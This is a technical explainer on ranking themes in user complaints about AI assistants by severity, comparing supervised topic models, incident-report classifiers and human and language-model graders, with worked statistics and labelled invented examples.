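Suppose a developer uses four severity grades, from minor to critical, with cut-points of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. A complaint with a theme score of 0 has a 73.1% chance of stopping at minor, because 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If it gets past minor, it has a 62.2% chance of stopping at moderate, and if it gets past moderate, a 50% chance of stopping at serious. The chance that it is critical is the chance that it never stops:

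0.269 × 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.05

A theme score of −2 lowers the three values to −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0. The chances of stopping fall to 26.9%, 18.2% and 11.9%, and the chance of reaching critical rises to 0.731 × 0.818 × 0.881 = 0.53.

| Theme score | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| −2 | 27% | 13% | 7% | 53% |

The sign follows from the formula, which gives the chance of stopping at a grade instead of going on to a worse one. A negative score makes stopping less likely at every step, so the most severe theme has the most negative coefficient. In the cumulative model, it has the most positive. Star ratings reverse the sign again because the lowest rating is the worst. A developer who reused the sort order from code written for star ratings would put log-in trouble at the top of the severity list and conversations about suicide at the bottom.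 Mankad and colleagues avoided this mistake by plotting the probability of each rating instead of the coefficients, and a severity list could similarly show each theme's probability of "critical".

The second row of the table is oddly shaped, with a 27% chance of minor and only 7% of serious, partly because the same theme score applies at every step. Mankad and colleagues also tried giving each step its own coefficients, but this did not fit significantly better on either app store, and on Google Play it raised the share of wrong predictions from 0.327 to 0.337. One coefficient per theme seems to be enough for star ratings. It is an open question whether it is enough for severity, where a theme can combine many trivial complaints with a few terrible ones.

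### How well it predicted app ratings

The reviews covered 162 versions of the three apps, from their launch until November 2014, and averaged fewer than 20 words. Mankad and colleagues analysed the two app stores separately. They counted single words and two-word phrases, and gave the rarer ones more weight. They used cross-validation to choose the number of themes, five for iTunes and four for Google Play. They kept the final quarter out of the training data and tested their predictions on its ratings.

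| Method | Share of ratings wrong, iTunes | Share of ratings wrong, Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised matrix factorisation | 0.299 | 0.327 |
| Lasso | 0.294 | 0.334 |
| Ordinal regression on every word | 0.319 | 0.377 |
| Unsupervised LDA, then ordinal regression | 0.320 | 0.376 |
| Supervised LDA | 0.712 | 0.639 |

Supervised matrix factorisation made about two fewer errors per hundred reviews on iTunes, and five fewer on Google Play, than the two-stage method using unsupervised LDA. The lasso did equally well without any themes. Supervised LDA scored very badly, but the comparison is unfair because the public software could only treat the ratings as a continuous, normally distributed response, while the other methods treated them as ordered grades.

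Like predictive R-squared, the share of wrong ratings could look excellent for a model that missed every critical complaint. It counts mistaking four stars for five as heavily as mistaking one star for five. If 70% of reviews gave five stars, a model that always guessed five would score 0.30.

The themes were more distinct than those from LDA. On iTunes, 59% of a theme's top 100 keywords appeared in no other theme, compared with 13% for LDA, although LDA's keywords tended to occur together in reviews more often. One theme, which Mankad and colleagues named "software bugs", included "crashes" and "glitch", but it also had "one star" among its top ten terms. Another contained "great", "awesome", "love" and "amazing", which mostly restate the star rating.

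Severity grades could produce the same kind of theme. "Hospital", "emergency" and "died" all predict a high grade, so they might form one theme that mixes drug errors, self-harm and bad first-aid advice. Reviewers should read those complaints, but the theme wouldn't help them much in finding a shared cause.

### Why the gain from supervision fades

Mankad and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial documents, for which they knew the right answers. With 100 documents of 2,000 words each, the typical prediction error was 0.999 for their method and 1.049 for unsupervised LDA followed by regression. Random noise alone accounted for an error of about 1.0, so their method's error was already almost as low as possible. With 10,000 documents, both methods had an error of 0.998. For 15-word documents, which are closer in length to app reviews, the errors were 1.040 and 1.088 with 100 documents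 and 1.032 for both methods with 10,000.

The objective uses only graded complaints, so the relevant sample size is the number of complaints that readers have graded. Even with millions of users, a company with 500 graded complaints is near the small end of the simulation, where supervision helped. The artificial themes were also about equally common, so the results don't show that a large sample would be enough to find a rare theme.

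### Themes that grew harsher at a steady volume

The most promising result for early warning came from the coefficients that change by quarter. In the third and fourth quarters of 2013, Kayak's average rating on iTunes dipped. People wrote about software bugs and new versions roughly as much as before, but they gave lower ratings when they did. Mankad and colleagues describe the themes as "increasingly toxic". Expedia's iTunes app had a similar period between the third quarter of 2012 and the third quarter of 2013.

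Counting the reviews in each theme would have missed this. The same could happen with an AI assistant. If an update turned vague answers about medication into confident wrong ones, users might complain as often as before, but about worse outcomes.

The study did not test early warning, though, because Mankad and colleagues analysed the whole history in retrospect, and the loadings they used for 2012 also depended on reviews from later quarters. To smooth the coefficients, they estimated each one from two quarters of data. A problem that began on 1 July would first affect an estimate at the end of September, and that estimate would also include reviews from April to June. They had no company records to confirm that the apps had become buggier, and suggested that developers check the themes with ordinary software testing.

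Another advantage of star ratings over severity grades is that every review comes with one. To notice a theme getting more severe, a developer would have to grade new complaints in that theme every month. If readers graded only ten medication complaints a month, one or two critical cases could change the coefficient a lot by chance.

### Keeping the themes tied to the text

Lindstrom, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Semi-Supervised Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, kept the part of NMF that Mankad and colleagues left out. Their software minimises

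‖X − WH‖² + λ‖θ₀ + Wθ − Y‖² subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

W holds each document's weights on the themes, H holds each theme's weights on the words, θ holds the theme coefficients and θ₀ is an intercept. The expression before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which measures how badly the themes rebuild the document-term matrix. The rest is the regression error, multiplied by a weight λ that the analyst chooses. With λ = 0, the method becomes ordinary NMF followed by a regression.

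Haddock, Kassab and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised NMF Models for Topic Modeling in Learning Tasks*, had already proposed a family of models with this structure for sorting documents into categories. Their models can include unlabelled documents, which count only towards the reconstruction error. A developer would need the same option, because most complaints would have no grade.

The fitting algorithm updates the document weights, the themes and the coefficients in turn. When it updates a document's weights, the rating acts like one extra word in that document's row, scaled by √λ.

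Lindstrom and colleagues prove that raising λ never makes the regression error worse. Write N₁ and R₁ for the reconstruction and regression errors of the best solution at λ₁, and N₂ and R₂ for those at a larger value λ₂. Each solution is the best at its own weight, so

N₁ + λ₁R₁ ≤ N₂ + λ₁R₂

N₂ + λ₂R₂ ≤ N₁ + λ₂R₁

Adding the two lines cancels the reconstruction errors and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, R₂ can't be larger than R₁.

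The theorem covers only the best possible solutions, which the algorithm may not find, and only the error on the training documents. It gives no assurance about new complaints, because the rating helps set a document's theme weights only in training. Hughes and colleagues criticised the same mismatch in supervised LDA, and a large λ makes it worse, much as repeating the label does. Lindstrom and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. They generated 100 documents from four themes. When they fitted more than four with a large λ, the error on test documents was seldom lower than with λ = 0 and often much higher.

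### The test on 228 teachers

The real data came from Rate My Professors, a website where students review their teachers. Each document combined all the comments about one professor, and the response was that professor's average rating from 1 to 5. Good ratings were far more common than bad ones, so Lindstrom and colleagues drew 57 professors from each quarter of the scale. This left 228 documents and 1,635 words.

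The best setting they tried was 11 themes with λ at about 0.215. Even at that λ, the rating had a lot of influence, because they had scaled each document's row to add up to one. If a document has 50 equally weighted words, failing to rebuild its row at all adds only 0.02 to the loss, while missing the rating by one star adds 0.215. The mean squared error on held-out documents was still about 0.75, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly nine tenths of a star. By a rough calculation, always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1.3.

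The model predicted some ratings as low as −2 and others above 7 on a 1-to-5 scale, because linear regression doesn't keep its output within a range. A continuation-ratio model can't produce out-of-range ratings. The model's predictions were also too high for the worst teachers. Professors rated between 1 and 2 had an average rating of 1.5, but their predicted ratings averaged 2.2. For professors rated 4 to 5, the average prediction was almost exactly right. A severity model with the same bias would underrate the most severe complaints.

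The most negative of the 11 themes had a coefficient of −5.52. Its top words were "stated", "according", "limited", "criteria", "participation", "late", "required", "discussions", "avoid" and "online". These might describe strict online courses or several different grievances, and Lindstrom and colleagues don't name the theme. If the themes were ranked by severity, a reviewer would open this one first.

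Some of the theme names they do give are doubtful. They link one negative theme to rants and sarcasm, but "pick" and "chance" make up 97% of its weight and "sarcastic" only 0.2%. "Worst" is the fourth word of a theme that raises the predicted rating. With so few documents, a theme can easily depend on a handful of comments, so a reviewer should read the complaints behind a theme before trusting its name.

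### Would the same themes come back?

Both methods begin from random numbers, and different starting points can lead to different themes. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (Belford, Mac Namee and Greene, 2017) measured this effect for the unsupervised versions. The researchers ran NMF and LDA 100 times each on ten collections of text, changing only the random start, then matched the themes across runs and compared their top ten words. A score of 1 means every run gave the same words. On a set of New York Times articles, NMF scored 0.76 and LDA 0.53. On posts from internet newsgroups, which are closer to complaints in style, NMF scored 0.66 and LDA 0.65. In the more extreme cases, whole themes appeared in some runs and not in others.

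On a severity list, "medication advice" could therefore rank second on one run and not appear on the next. Lindstrom and colleagues sensibly recommend running the algorithm many times and looking for the best solution, but two runs can fit almost equally well and still rank the themes differently.

Belford and colleagues tested two remedies. One calculates the starting point from the data instead of drawing it at random, which gave perfect scores on eight of the ten collections but only 0.81 on the newsgroup posts. The other fits 100 models, each leaving out a tenth of the documents, then runs NMF again on all their themes. This raised the newsgroup score to 0.93. Belford and colleagues also warn that a method can be stable and still give poor themes, since an arbitrary fixed starting point would produce the same bad answer every time.

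*Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (Phelan and Campbell, 2025) removes the randomness by requiring every theme to have an anchor word, a word with weight in that theme and no other. Once the analyst has fixed the anchors, the problem has a single best solution. The method would work poorly on short complaints, because a document with no anchor word has no themes. If "ibuprofen" is the anchor for medication advice, a complaint that mentions only "aspirin" gets no weight on that theme. The paper's automatic procedure for choosing anchors also favours frequent words, so a developer would probably have to choose the anchors for rare harms by hand.

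Changing the vocabulary slightly is another way to test stability. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) compares repeated fits after deleting words at random, and recommends a statistic called multivariate omega to measure how well they agree. A developer could more simply refit the model 50 times and record each theme's severity rank. A theme that ranks in the top three in 48 fits deserves more trust than one that does so in only 12.

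### Coefficients that depend on the scale

Ranking themes by coefficient can be meaningless even when the themes are fixed. In Mankad and colleagues' model, multiplying all of a theme's loadings by four and dividing its coefficient by four leaves every prediction unchanged. If medication advice has a coefficient of −2.0 and wrong answers has −0.8, rescaling medication advice this way changes its coefficient to −0.5, so it ranks as less severe than wrong answers.

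Mankad and colleagues tried adding constraints to fix the scale, but dropped them because they made fitting more complicated without noticeably improving the solution. That was reasonable for prediction, but it affects their plots of rating probabilities. The plots show the probabilities for a hypothetical review with a weight of exactly one on a single theme, and the size of "one" depends on the scale. The finding about Kayak stands because it follows one theme over time, and that theme's loadings don't change. The heights of two themes can't be validly compared without a common scale.

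Lindstrom and colleagues solve the problem by making each theme's word weights add up to one. A developer could also multiply each coefficient by the theme's typical weight in the complaints where it is the main theme. This product stays the same no matter how the software scales the loadings, and it measures how much the theme usually raises or lowers a complaint's severity.

In the teacher study, the order of the coefficients is more informative than their signs. Each document's theme weights add up to about one, so the intercept can shift, like the cut-points in supervised LDA, if all the coefficients shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. Lindstrom and colleagues interpret the intercept of 2.4 as the rating of a document with no themes, but almost no such documents exist.

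### Rare themes

The themes that a safety team most wants to find are likely to be rare. In the invented week of 10,460 complaints, 31 concerned medication and nine concerned suicide. A random sample of 500 for grading would contain one or two medication complaints on average, and usually none about suicide. The readers would have to grade extra complaints from themes suspected of being dangerous, then correct for this oversampling.

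Ungraded complaints don't solve the problem either. *Word Network Topic Model* (2014) explains that most topic models look for themes that make the whole collection most probable, so they tend to miss rare ones. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) compared fitted models with reference lists of topics and found that models with few themes covered only the large topics, while models with more themes also covered small ones. The four and five themes in the travel-app study were enough to predict star ratings, but with so few themes, a harm in 0.3% of complaints would almost certainly not get its own.

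When a rare theme does appear, its word list may mislead. *Distributed Asymmetric Allocation* (2025) reports that a common default setting in LDA, which assumes all themes are about equally frequent, attached frequent words to rare themes. It recommends checking the top words of rare themes in particular.

A developer can also guide the software towards a chosen subject. Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025), in *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics*, looked for discussion of mental health in YouTube comments, where it is rare and often brief. They supplied one list of relevant words and reserved several themes for the subject. Each of those themes must give at least a minimum share of its weight to listed words, and can have only limited weight in comments that contain none of them. The software determines how to divide the subject into themes.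 This method recovered themes better than several existing methods on artificial data and found mental-health themes in the real comments. For AI complaints, a list of drug names and words about self-harm would be easy to write, but it could only help with harms that somebody had already thought of.

Users can also give examples instead of words. In *Topic Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, MacMillan and Wilson (2017) let users mark which known themes a document may contain. They found that marked documents may have no effect if there are few of them, so they gave those documents more weight in proportion to their scarcity. With 500 marked complaints out of 10,460, each would count about 21 times. Marking 20% of a set of news articles gave clear gains, but on medical abstracts ordinary NMF did better until people had marked about half.

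### How cleaning the text can delete the warning

A rare harm can disappear from the data before the model is fitted, because analysts usually remove infrequent words to save computing time and reduce noise. Mankad and colleagues dropped every term that appeared in fewer than 20 reviews, Belford and colleagues used the same limit, and Lindstrom and colleagues dropped words that appeared in fewer than 1% of documents.

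Suppose "pharmacist" appears in 12 of the week's 31 medication complaints, "ibuprofen" appears in eight, and neither appears elsewhere. A minimum of 20 complaints deletes both words. A minimum of 1% deletes every word found in fewer than 105 complaints, including any word specific to medication or suicide, because the two have only 40 complaints between them. The complaint about the blood thinner would be left with words like "asked", "told" and "fine", and the model would very likely put it under wrong answers.

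Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality*, ran simulations with LDA and found that removing rare words improved the themes, even when they removed a considerable share of the vocabulary. But they studied the quality of the themes in general, and removing rare words can improve most themes while erasing the one about drug interactions.

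The developer could keep a list of safety words that the software never deletes. It could also replace every drug name with a single term such as "drug-name", which might then appear in nearly all 31 complaints and pass the limit of 20. Phelan and Campbell similarly merged different ways of writing the same style of beer in beer reviews. The usual weighting makes each use of a rare word count for more, provided the word hasn't been deleted. Under the formula Mankad and colleagues used, a word found in 31 complaints counts for 5.8 per use, and one found in 2,140 counts for 1.6.

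Fitting the model to a year of complaints would also bring rare but established words above the limit. It wouldn't help with a new harm, because the words used to describe it start out rare.

### Overlapping themes and uncertain ranks

Some themes will tend to appear in the same complaints. For example, users who complain about medication advice may often mention a mental-health condition as well. If two themes always had equal weights, coefficients of −2 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and −2, or −1 and −1, so the model could estimate their combined effect well but have no basis for ranking one above the other. *Optimal estimation of sparse topic models* (2020) lists conditions for estimating themes well, including similar theme frequencies and low correlation between themes. Complaints about AI assistants would probably violate both. When two themes overlap heavily, it makes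 more sense to rank them as a pair.

Standard confidence intervals can also make the ranking look far more certain than it is. Jiang (2026), in *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates*, simulated the common practice of estimating each document's theme shares and then using them in a regression as if they were known. With ten themes and 100 words per document, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 53% of the time with 3,000 documents, and only 29% of the time with 15,000.

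More data made the intervals worse because the documents were short. A hundred words give only a rough estimate of a document's theme shares, however many other documents there are, and the errors in these estimates bias the coefficients. As documents are added, the intervals shrink around the wrong values. Even when Jiang supplied the true themes, coverage fell from 61% to 27%. Complaints are often much shorter than 100 words, so the bias could be larger. This problem applies less directly to Mankad and colleagues' method, whose theme weights are weighted word counts rather than estimates of a hidden share, but that method still has to estimate the loadings.

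Jiang's alternative estimates the coefficients from how often words occur together and with high or low responses, without estimating any document's theme shares. In the same tests, its intervals contained the true value at least 96% of the time on average, but they were much wider. With 3,000 documents, the average interval was 0.45 wide, while the true coefficients were only 0.1 apart, so an interval could span four or five neighbouring ranks. With 15,000 documents, the average width fell to 0.11. The estimator assumes an LDA model and a linear response, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to severity grades.

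A more general approach is the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the complaints. Phelan and Campbell hold the anchor words fixed because the themes must keep their meaning from one resample to the next. A developer could likewise hold the themes fixed, re-estimate the coefficients in each resample, and report a range of ranks for each theme. If medication advice ranked anywhere from first to fourth of 40 themes, its exact rank would be unknown, but a reviewer would still have good reason to read its complaints promptly.

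## Grading severity from text: hospital and AI incident reports

A bootstrap can't reveal errors in the severity grades, because every resample reuses the same grades. If readers consistently grade complaints about medication too low, every refitted model will rank medication advice too low. A developer could take its grades from users' star ratings, users' own judgements of severity, trained reviewers, a language model, or records of what later happened to the user. These sources measure different things. Studies of hospital reports and AI incidents also suggest that severity is much harder to judge than subject, for both people and models.

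### What each kind of grade measures

Stars measure how satisfied a user is with the product. Suppose a developer trains a model on app reviews and turns stars into severity by subtracting them from five. Here are two invented reviews:

| Review | Stars | Severity from stars | A trained reviewer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charged me twice and nobody answers my emails." | 1 | 4 | Minor |
| "He's the only one who understands me. I've stopped seeing my therapist!" | 5 | 0 | Serious |

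The model would link "charged" with severe reviews and "therapist" with harmless ones, so it would predict lower severity for a later complaint that mentioned a therapist. Collecting more reviews wouldn't fix this error, because users often like replies that harm them. If the developer kept only one- and two-star reviews, it would lose the companion review.

A complaint form could instead ask users how serious the problem was, but their answers would depend on what they know. The user with the blood thinner learned of the danger only from a pharmacist. Even professionals rate severity poorly. Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, cite a British study of medication errors in which severity ratings differed between professions, among members of the same profession, and when the same person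 rated at different times. They add that hospital staff often hesitate to give high ratings and submit many reports with no rating.

A trained reviewer grades what the text describes, following written guidelines that must specify whether the grade measures how badly the service failed or how badly the person was hurt. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, recorded both for 1,816 complaints to public clinics in Singapore. Trained coders graded 378 complaints (20.8%) as high severity, but found moderate harm in only 84 and major harm in one. Ranking themes by service failure could therefore produce a very different order from ranking them by harm.

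Outcomes such as a hospital stay or a death come closest to measuring actual harm, but they arrive late, the company rarely learns of them, and they depend partly on luck. The user with the blood thinner came to no harm, so grading by outcome would put that complaint at the bottom of the scale, although the same advice could kill someone else. Outcomes are therefore more useful for checking other grades than for training an early-warning model.

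A language model can apply a reviewer's guidelines to every complaint, so the invented company could grade all 10,460 of its weekly complaints instead of 500. This would largely remove the shortage of graded examples. Whether it is an improvement depends on how well the model's grades match those of careful people.

### Hospital reports, from low to extreme risk

Wang and colleagues tested how well software could grade the severity of errors and accidents from the reports that Australian hospital staff write about them. Their data came from 137,522 reports submitted across one state in 2011 and 28,159 from a teaching hospital with a different reporting system. The reports averaged about 79 and 63 words respectively, somewhat longer than most app reviews.

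Each report had a severity assessment code of extreme, high, medium or low risk, which combines how bad the consequences were with how likely the incident is to happen again. The staff member who wrote the report chose the code, and a local manager trained in the system checked it. Wang and colleagues treated the checked codes as correct.

Their software was a classifier, which predicts a grade directly from the words without finding themes. It recorded only whether each word appeared in a report. For each of the six pairs of grades, they trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. To grade a new report, the software repeatedly compared two grades and eliminated one until only one was left.

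They trained it on equal numbers of reports, 290 for each grade. Then they tested it on samples with realistic proportions, in which extreme-risk reports made up about 0.5% of the total or less:

| Grade | State: reports | State: share found | State: share of flags correct | Hospital: reports | Hospital: share found | Hospital: share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 25 | 84% | 11% | 23 | 83% | 7% |
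| High | 95 | 43% | 7% | 105 | 16% | 10% |
| Medium | 2,198 | 36% | 52% | 2,609 | 47% | 50% |
| Low | 2,519 | 62% | 61% | 3,213 | 58% | 62% |

In the state sample, the software flagged 188 reports, 4% of the total. A reviewer who read only those would have seen 21 of the 25 extreme reports and about 167 false alarms, whereas 188 reports chosen at random would have included about one extreme report.

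The false alarms occur mostly because extreme reports are rare. On a balanced test set with 29 reports of each grade, 92% of the extreme flags were correct, because the software wrongly flagged only two of the 87 less serious reports, or 2.3%. In the state sample it wrongly flagged a similar share of the less serious reports, about 3.5%, but there were 192 of them for every extreme one.

The results for high-risk reports are more worrying. At the teaching hospital, the software recognised only 17 of 105 and often confused high risk with medium risk. Wang and colleagues note that the definitions of these two grades overlap, so people find them hard to separate too. A complaint system with four grades could have the same problem with "moderate" and "serious". The blood-thinner complaint falls near that boundary.

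Readers would have to grade about 56,000 complaints to collect 290 critical ones for training if critical complaints were as rare as extreme reports were in the state sample.

### What the classifier and the people got wrong

Many false alarms came from words that often appear in serious reports. The software flagged a report about a problem with a death certificate because it contained the word "death", and flagged reports of patients leaving without permission because they mentioned that staff had notified the police. A topic model would make many of the same mistakes because it also works from word counts, while a current language model would avoid most of them by processing the whole sentence.

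Between 70% and 85% of the false alarms described minor consequences or near misses, where staff wrote about a bad outcome they had avoided. Wang and colleagues count these as errors, but a developer looking for early warnings might want to see them, including near misses such as "My pharmacist says I could have bled."

The human graders also made errors. When Wang and colleagues examined the software's mistakes, they found 18 extreme incidents involving patient deaths that the graders had missed. In the two realistic test samples, the graders had coded 48 reports as extreme. If all 18 missed incidents came from those samples, the graders missed more than a quarter of the extreme incidents in them.

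*Implant Files*, an investigation of medical devices by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration manually reviews every device report that notes a death but can't review most of the others. If someone records a death as an injury, the agency is much less likely to read the report.

### How the AI Incident Tracker grades harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade events in the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original procedure, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident:

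1. The model read the raw reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms by category.
2. In a separate call, the model graded the severity of each listed harm, without seeing the original reports.

Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong grades. The same separation could help with complaints, where an angry tone might otherwise raise the grade. But a detail missing from the summary can't affect the grade. If the first call reduced the blood-thinner complaint to "user received inaccurate health information", the second would have little basis for grading it as serious.

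The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace errors. In early spot-checks, Mylius found that the tool's severity grade differed from a human's by one or two points for around 20% of incidents.

The scale has since grown from 10 categories of harm to 13, and now includes psychological harm. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the scale rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot could be similarly hard to grade, because no single message has to look severe.

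MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents on the original ten categories, then discussed their differences and agreed on final grades. Eight language models graded the same incidents.

MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the distance between two grades. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between levels 1 and 2. The formula is

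κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two reviewers scored only 0.31 on harm severity, which means that their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 when MIT compared them with the agreed grades.

That is a low standard for the models. The comparison is also uneven, because discussion had probably removed some of the individual reviewers' mistakes from the agreed grades. That would make the agreed grades easier to match than one reviewer's first attempt. With only ten incidents, the check can't show how well any model recognises the most serious harms.

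A model can also give different answers when run again on the same text. MIT ran each model three times, and across all its classification tasks Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 69%. A developer could have a model grade each complaint several times and send those with varying grades to a person, but this would miss any complaint that the model gives the same wrong grade every time.

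### When people and models agree

Koh and colleagues ran the test that most resembles grading complaints about an AI assistant. They gave the clinic complaints to GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far less capable than today's models. The models agreed well with the coders on a complaint's broad subject, with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.62. Kappa was only 0.20 to 0.24 for severity, even though the models received the correct category as a hint, and 0.11 to 0.18 for harm.

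Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the coders' harm grade 75.0% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answered "minimal harm" would have.

More explicit criteria can produce much better results. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six mental-health clinicians to grade chatbots' responses in 90 simulated conversations, many with users at risk of suicide. The clinicians trained together and used a 30-item form listing specific behaviours, such as failing to give a crisis contact. Any one of the behaviours listed as most dangerous was enough for a grade of "high potential for harm". The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. GPT-4o, using the same form, scored 0.81 against their majority grades.

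The task was in some ways easier than grading complaints. The graders could read the whole conversation, while a reader of complaints often has only the user's summary. They also graded what the chatbot did, not what happened to the user afterwards. Even so, the four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as graders missed between 15% and 23% of the "high potential for harm" ratings. When a complaint includes the conversation, a developer could grade that conversation with a similar form.

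*MHSafeEval* (2026) found weaker agreement on harmful counselling replies. Its model and human graders agreed on whether a reply was harmful 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The model caught more than 91% of the replies that people called harmful, so it might work as a first filter. However, this test gives little evidence of whether it can tell a serious reply from a critical one.

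Different models also apply different standards. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every model tested called comments hateful more readily than the median person did, and models from the same company could differ greatly. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and models rated how harmful stereotypes were. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated them up to about one point lower than people did, while several OpenAI models were close to the human average. Most of the difference between model families disappeared once the researchers subtracted each grader's average rating.

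A constant shift of this kind doesn't change the order of themes, as long as the same model grades everything. But if the company switched models in April, every theme might seem more severe that month. The company could have both models grade the same few hundred complaints and correct for the difference. *StereoTales* also found that people use the top of the scale more freely than models, so the correction should check the critical grade separately.

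### When a 3 is no worse than a 1

People also use the same scale differently, and an overall correlation can miss this. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied how raters grouped by ethnicity, age and gender scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained experts had separately marked each image safe or unsafe using written guidelines.

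Their main measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether a higher score from a group really means a more severe image. For each score, they calculated the share of images with exactly that score that the experts called unsafe. Ideally, this share rises with every step. Here are two invented groups:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share unsafe | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
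| Group B: share unsafe | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.33 |

The calculation compares the share at each score with the highest share reached at or below each lower score, adds up the differences, and divides by 6, the largest possible total on this scale. The differences add up to 4.0 for group A and 2.0 for group B. In group B, a score of 3 does not indicate anything worse than a score of 1.

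A second measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A group can do well on this measure even if its middle scores mean little.

Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision areas against the experts' labels, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. Standard statistics such as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, closely tracked how well groups separated safe from unsafe images and largely failed to show the difference.

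Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when Mishra and colleagues used the other crowd raters' judgements as the standard, but not when they used the experts' labels. They suggest that the crowd's judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, and they warn against using the measures to exclude anyone. Someone rating complaints could therefore score low because they were careless or because they noticed a harm that the others missed.

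People also tend to disagree most over fairly serious cases. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts, and their ratings varied most at intermediate to high levels of harm. A developer with a limited budget should therefore reread complaints that look moderate or serious, rather than those about log-in trouble.

### Correcting for strict and careless readers

A supervised topic model can estimate the readers' habits while it finds the themes. Rodrigues, Lourenço and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds*, extended supervised LDA by giving each reader a bias, meaning how far they grade too high or too low on average, and a precision, meaning how consistent they are. The model's estimate of a document's true score is then

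m = (p₀t + Σ pᵣ(yᵣ − bᵣ)) / (p₀ + Σ pᵣ)

Here t is the score that the themes predict, and p₀ is the precision of that prediction. For each reader r, yᵣ is the grade, bᵣ is the bias and pᵣ is the precision.

Suppose one reader grades a complaint 3 but usually grades one point too high, so the corrected grade is 2. A second, unbiased reader grades it 2. If both readers have a precision of 4, and the themes predict a grade of 1.5 with a precision of 1, the estimate is (1 × 1.5 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 9 = 1.94. The plain average of the two original grades would be 2.5.

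Rodrigues and colleagues tested this on 1,500 film reviews. About five paid online workers read each review and guessed how much the critic had liked the film. The typical worker did worse than someone who always guessed the average rating, with a mean R-squared of −0.39, but the average of the workers' guesses reached 0.83. The new model predicted the ratings of other reviews better than supervised LDA trained on the averaged guesses. A developer would probably get most of the benefit from having several people read each complaint.

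The correction can understate rare harms, because it treats the themes' prediction like another reader's grade. If a single reader with a precision of 1 grades a complaint 3, and the themes predict 0.5 with equal precision, the estimate falls to 1.75. That helps if the reader made a mistake, but if the complaint describes a new danger in ordinary words, the model discounts the grade of the one reader who noticed it. The method also can't correct a bias that every reader shares. Estimating a single bias per reader can't fix a scale like group B's either, where three different scores mean the same thing.

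### What errors in the top grade do to the ranking

Suppose 20 of the 10,460 complaints in the invented week are truly critical. Readers recognise 17 of them but also wrongly mark 1% of the other complaints, about 104, as critical. About 86% of the critical grades are then wrong, even though the readers judged nearly 99% of all the complaints correctly.

If the errors are spread evenly, about 44 would be in log-in trouble and 39 in subscription price, and a ranking by the number of critical complaints would put those two themes at the top. A ranking by the share of complaints graded critical would be much more reliable, because only 1% of log-in complaints would be graded critical, compared with 19% of medication advice complaints (six of 31).

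In small samples, a few grading errors can hide a real difference in severity between themes. For example, readers might grade ten complaints about medication advice and ten about voice mode on a scale from 0 (minor) to 3 (critical). If two of the medication complaints are critical and the other 18 complaints are minor, the true averages are 0.6 and 0. But one reader might grade a critical medication complaint as minor because its tone is calm, and another might grade a voice-mode complaint as critical because the user wrote that the constant interruptions were "killing me". Both themes would then average 0.3.

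A model with ordered grades can be even more sensitive to a grading mistake. In the cumulative probit model, log-in trouble had a coefficient of −1.4 and the threshold for critical was 2.5, so a complaint entirely about logging in has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of being critical. If a reader marks one as critical by mistake, the model's log loss on that complaint is about 9.9 nats, compared with 1.4 for a pure guess. The software can reduce that loss by raising the coefficient for log-in trouble or by moving the user's unusual words into a more severe theme. A developer could cap the loss at about 6 nats by building in a 1% chance that a grade is random.

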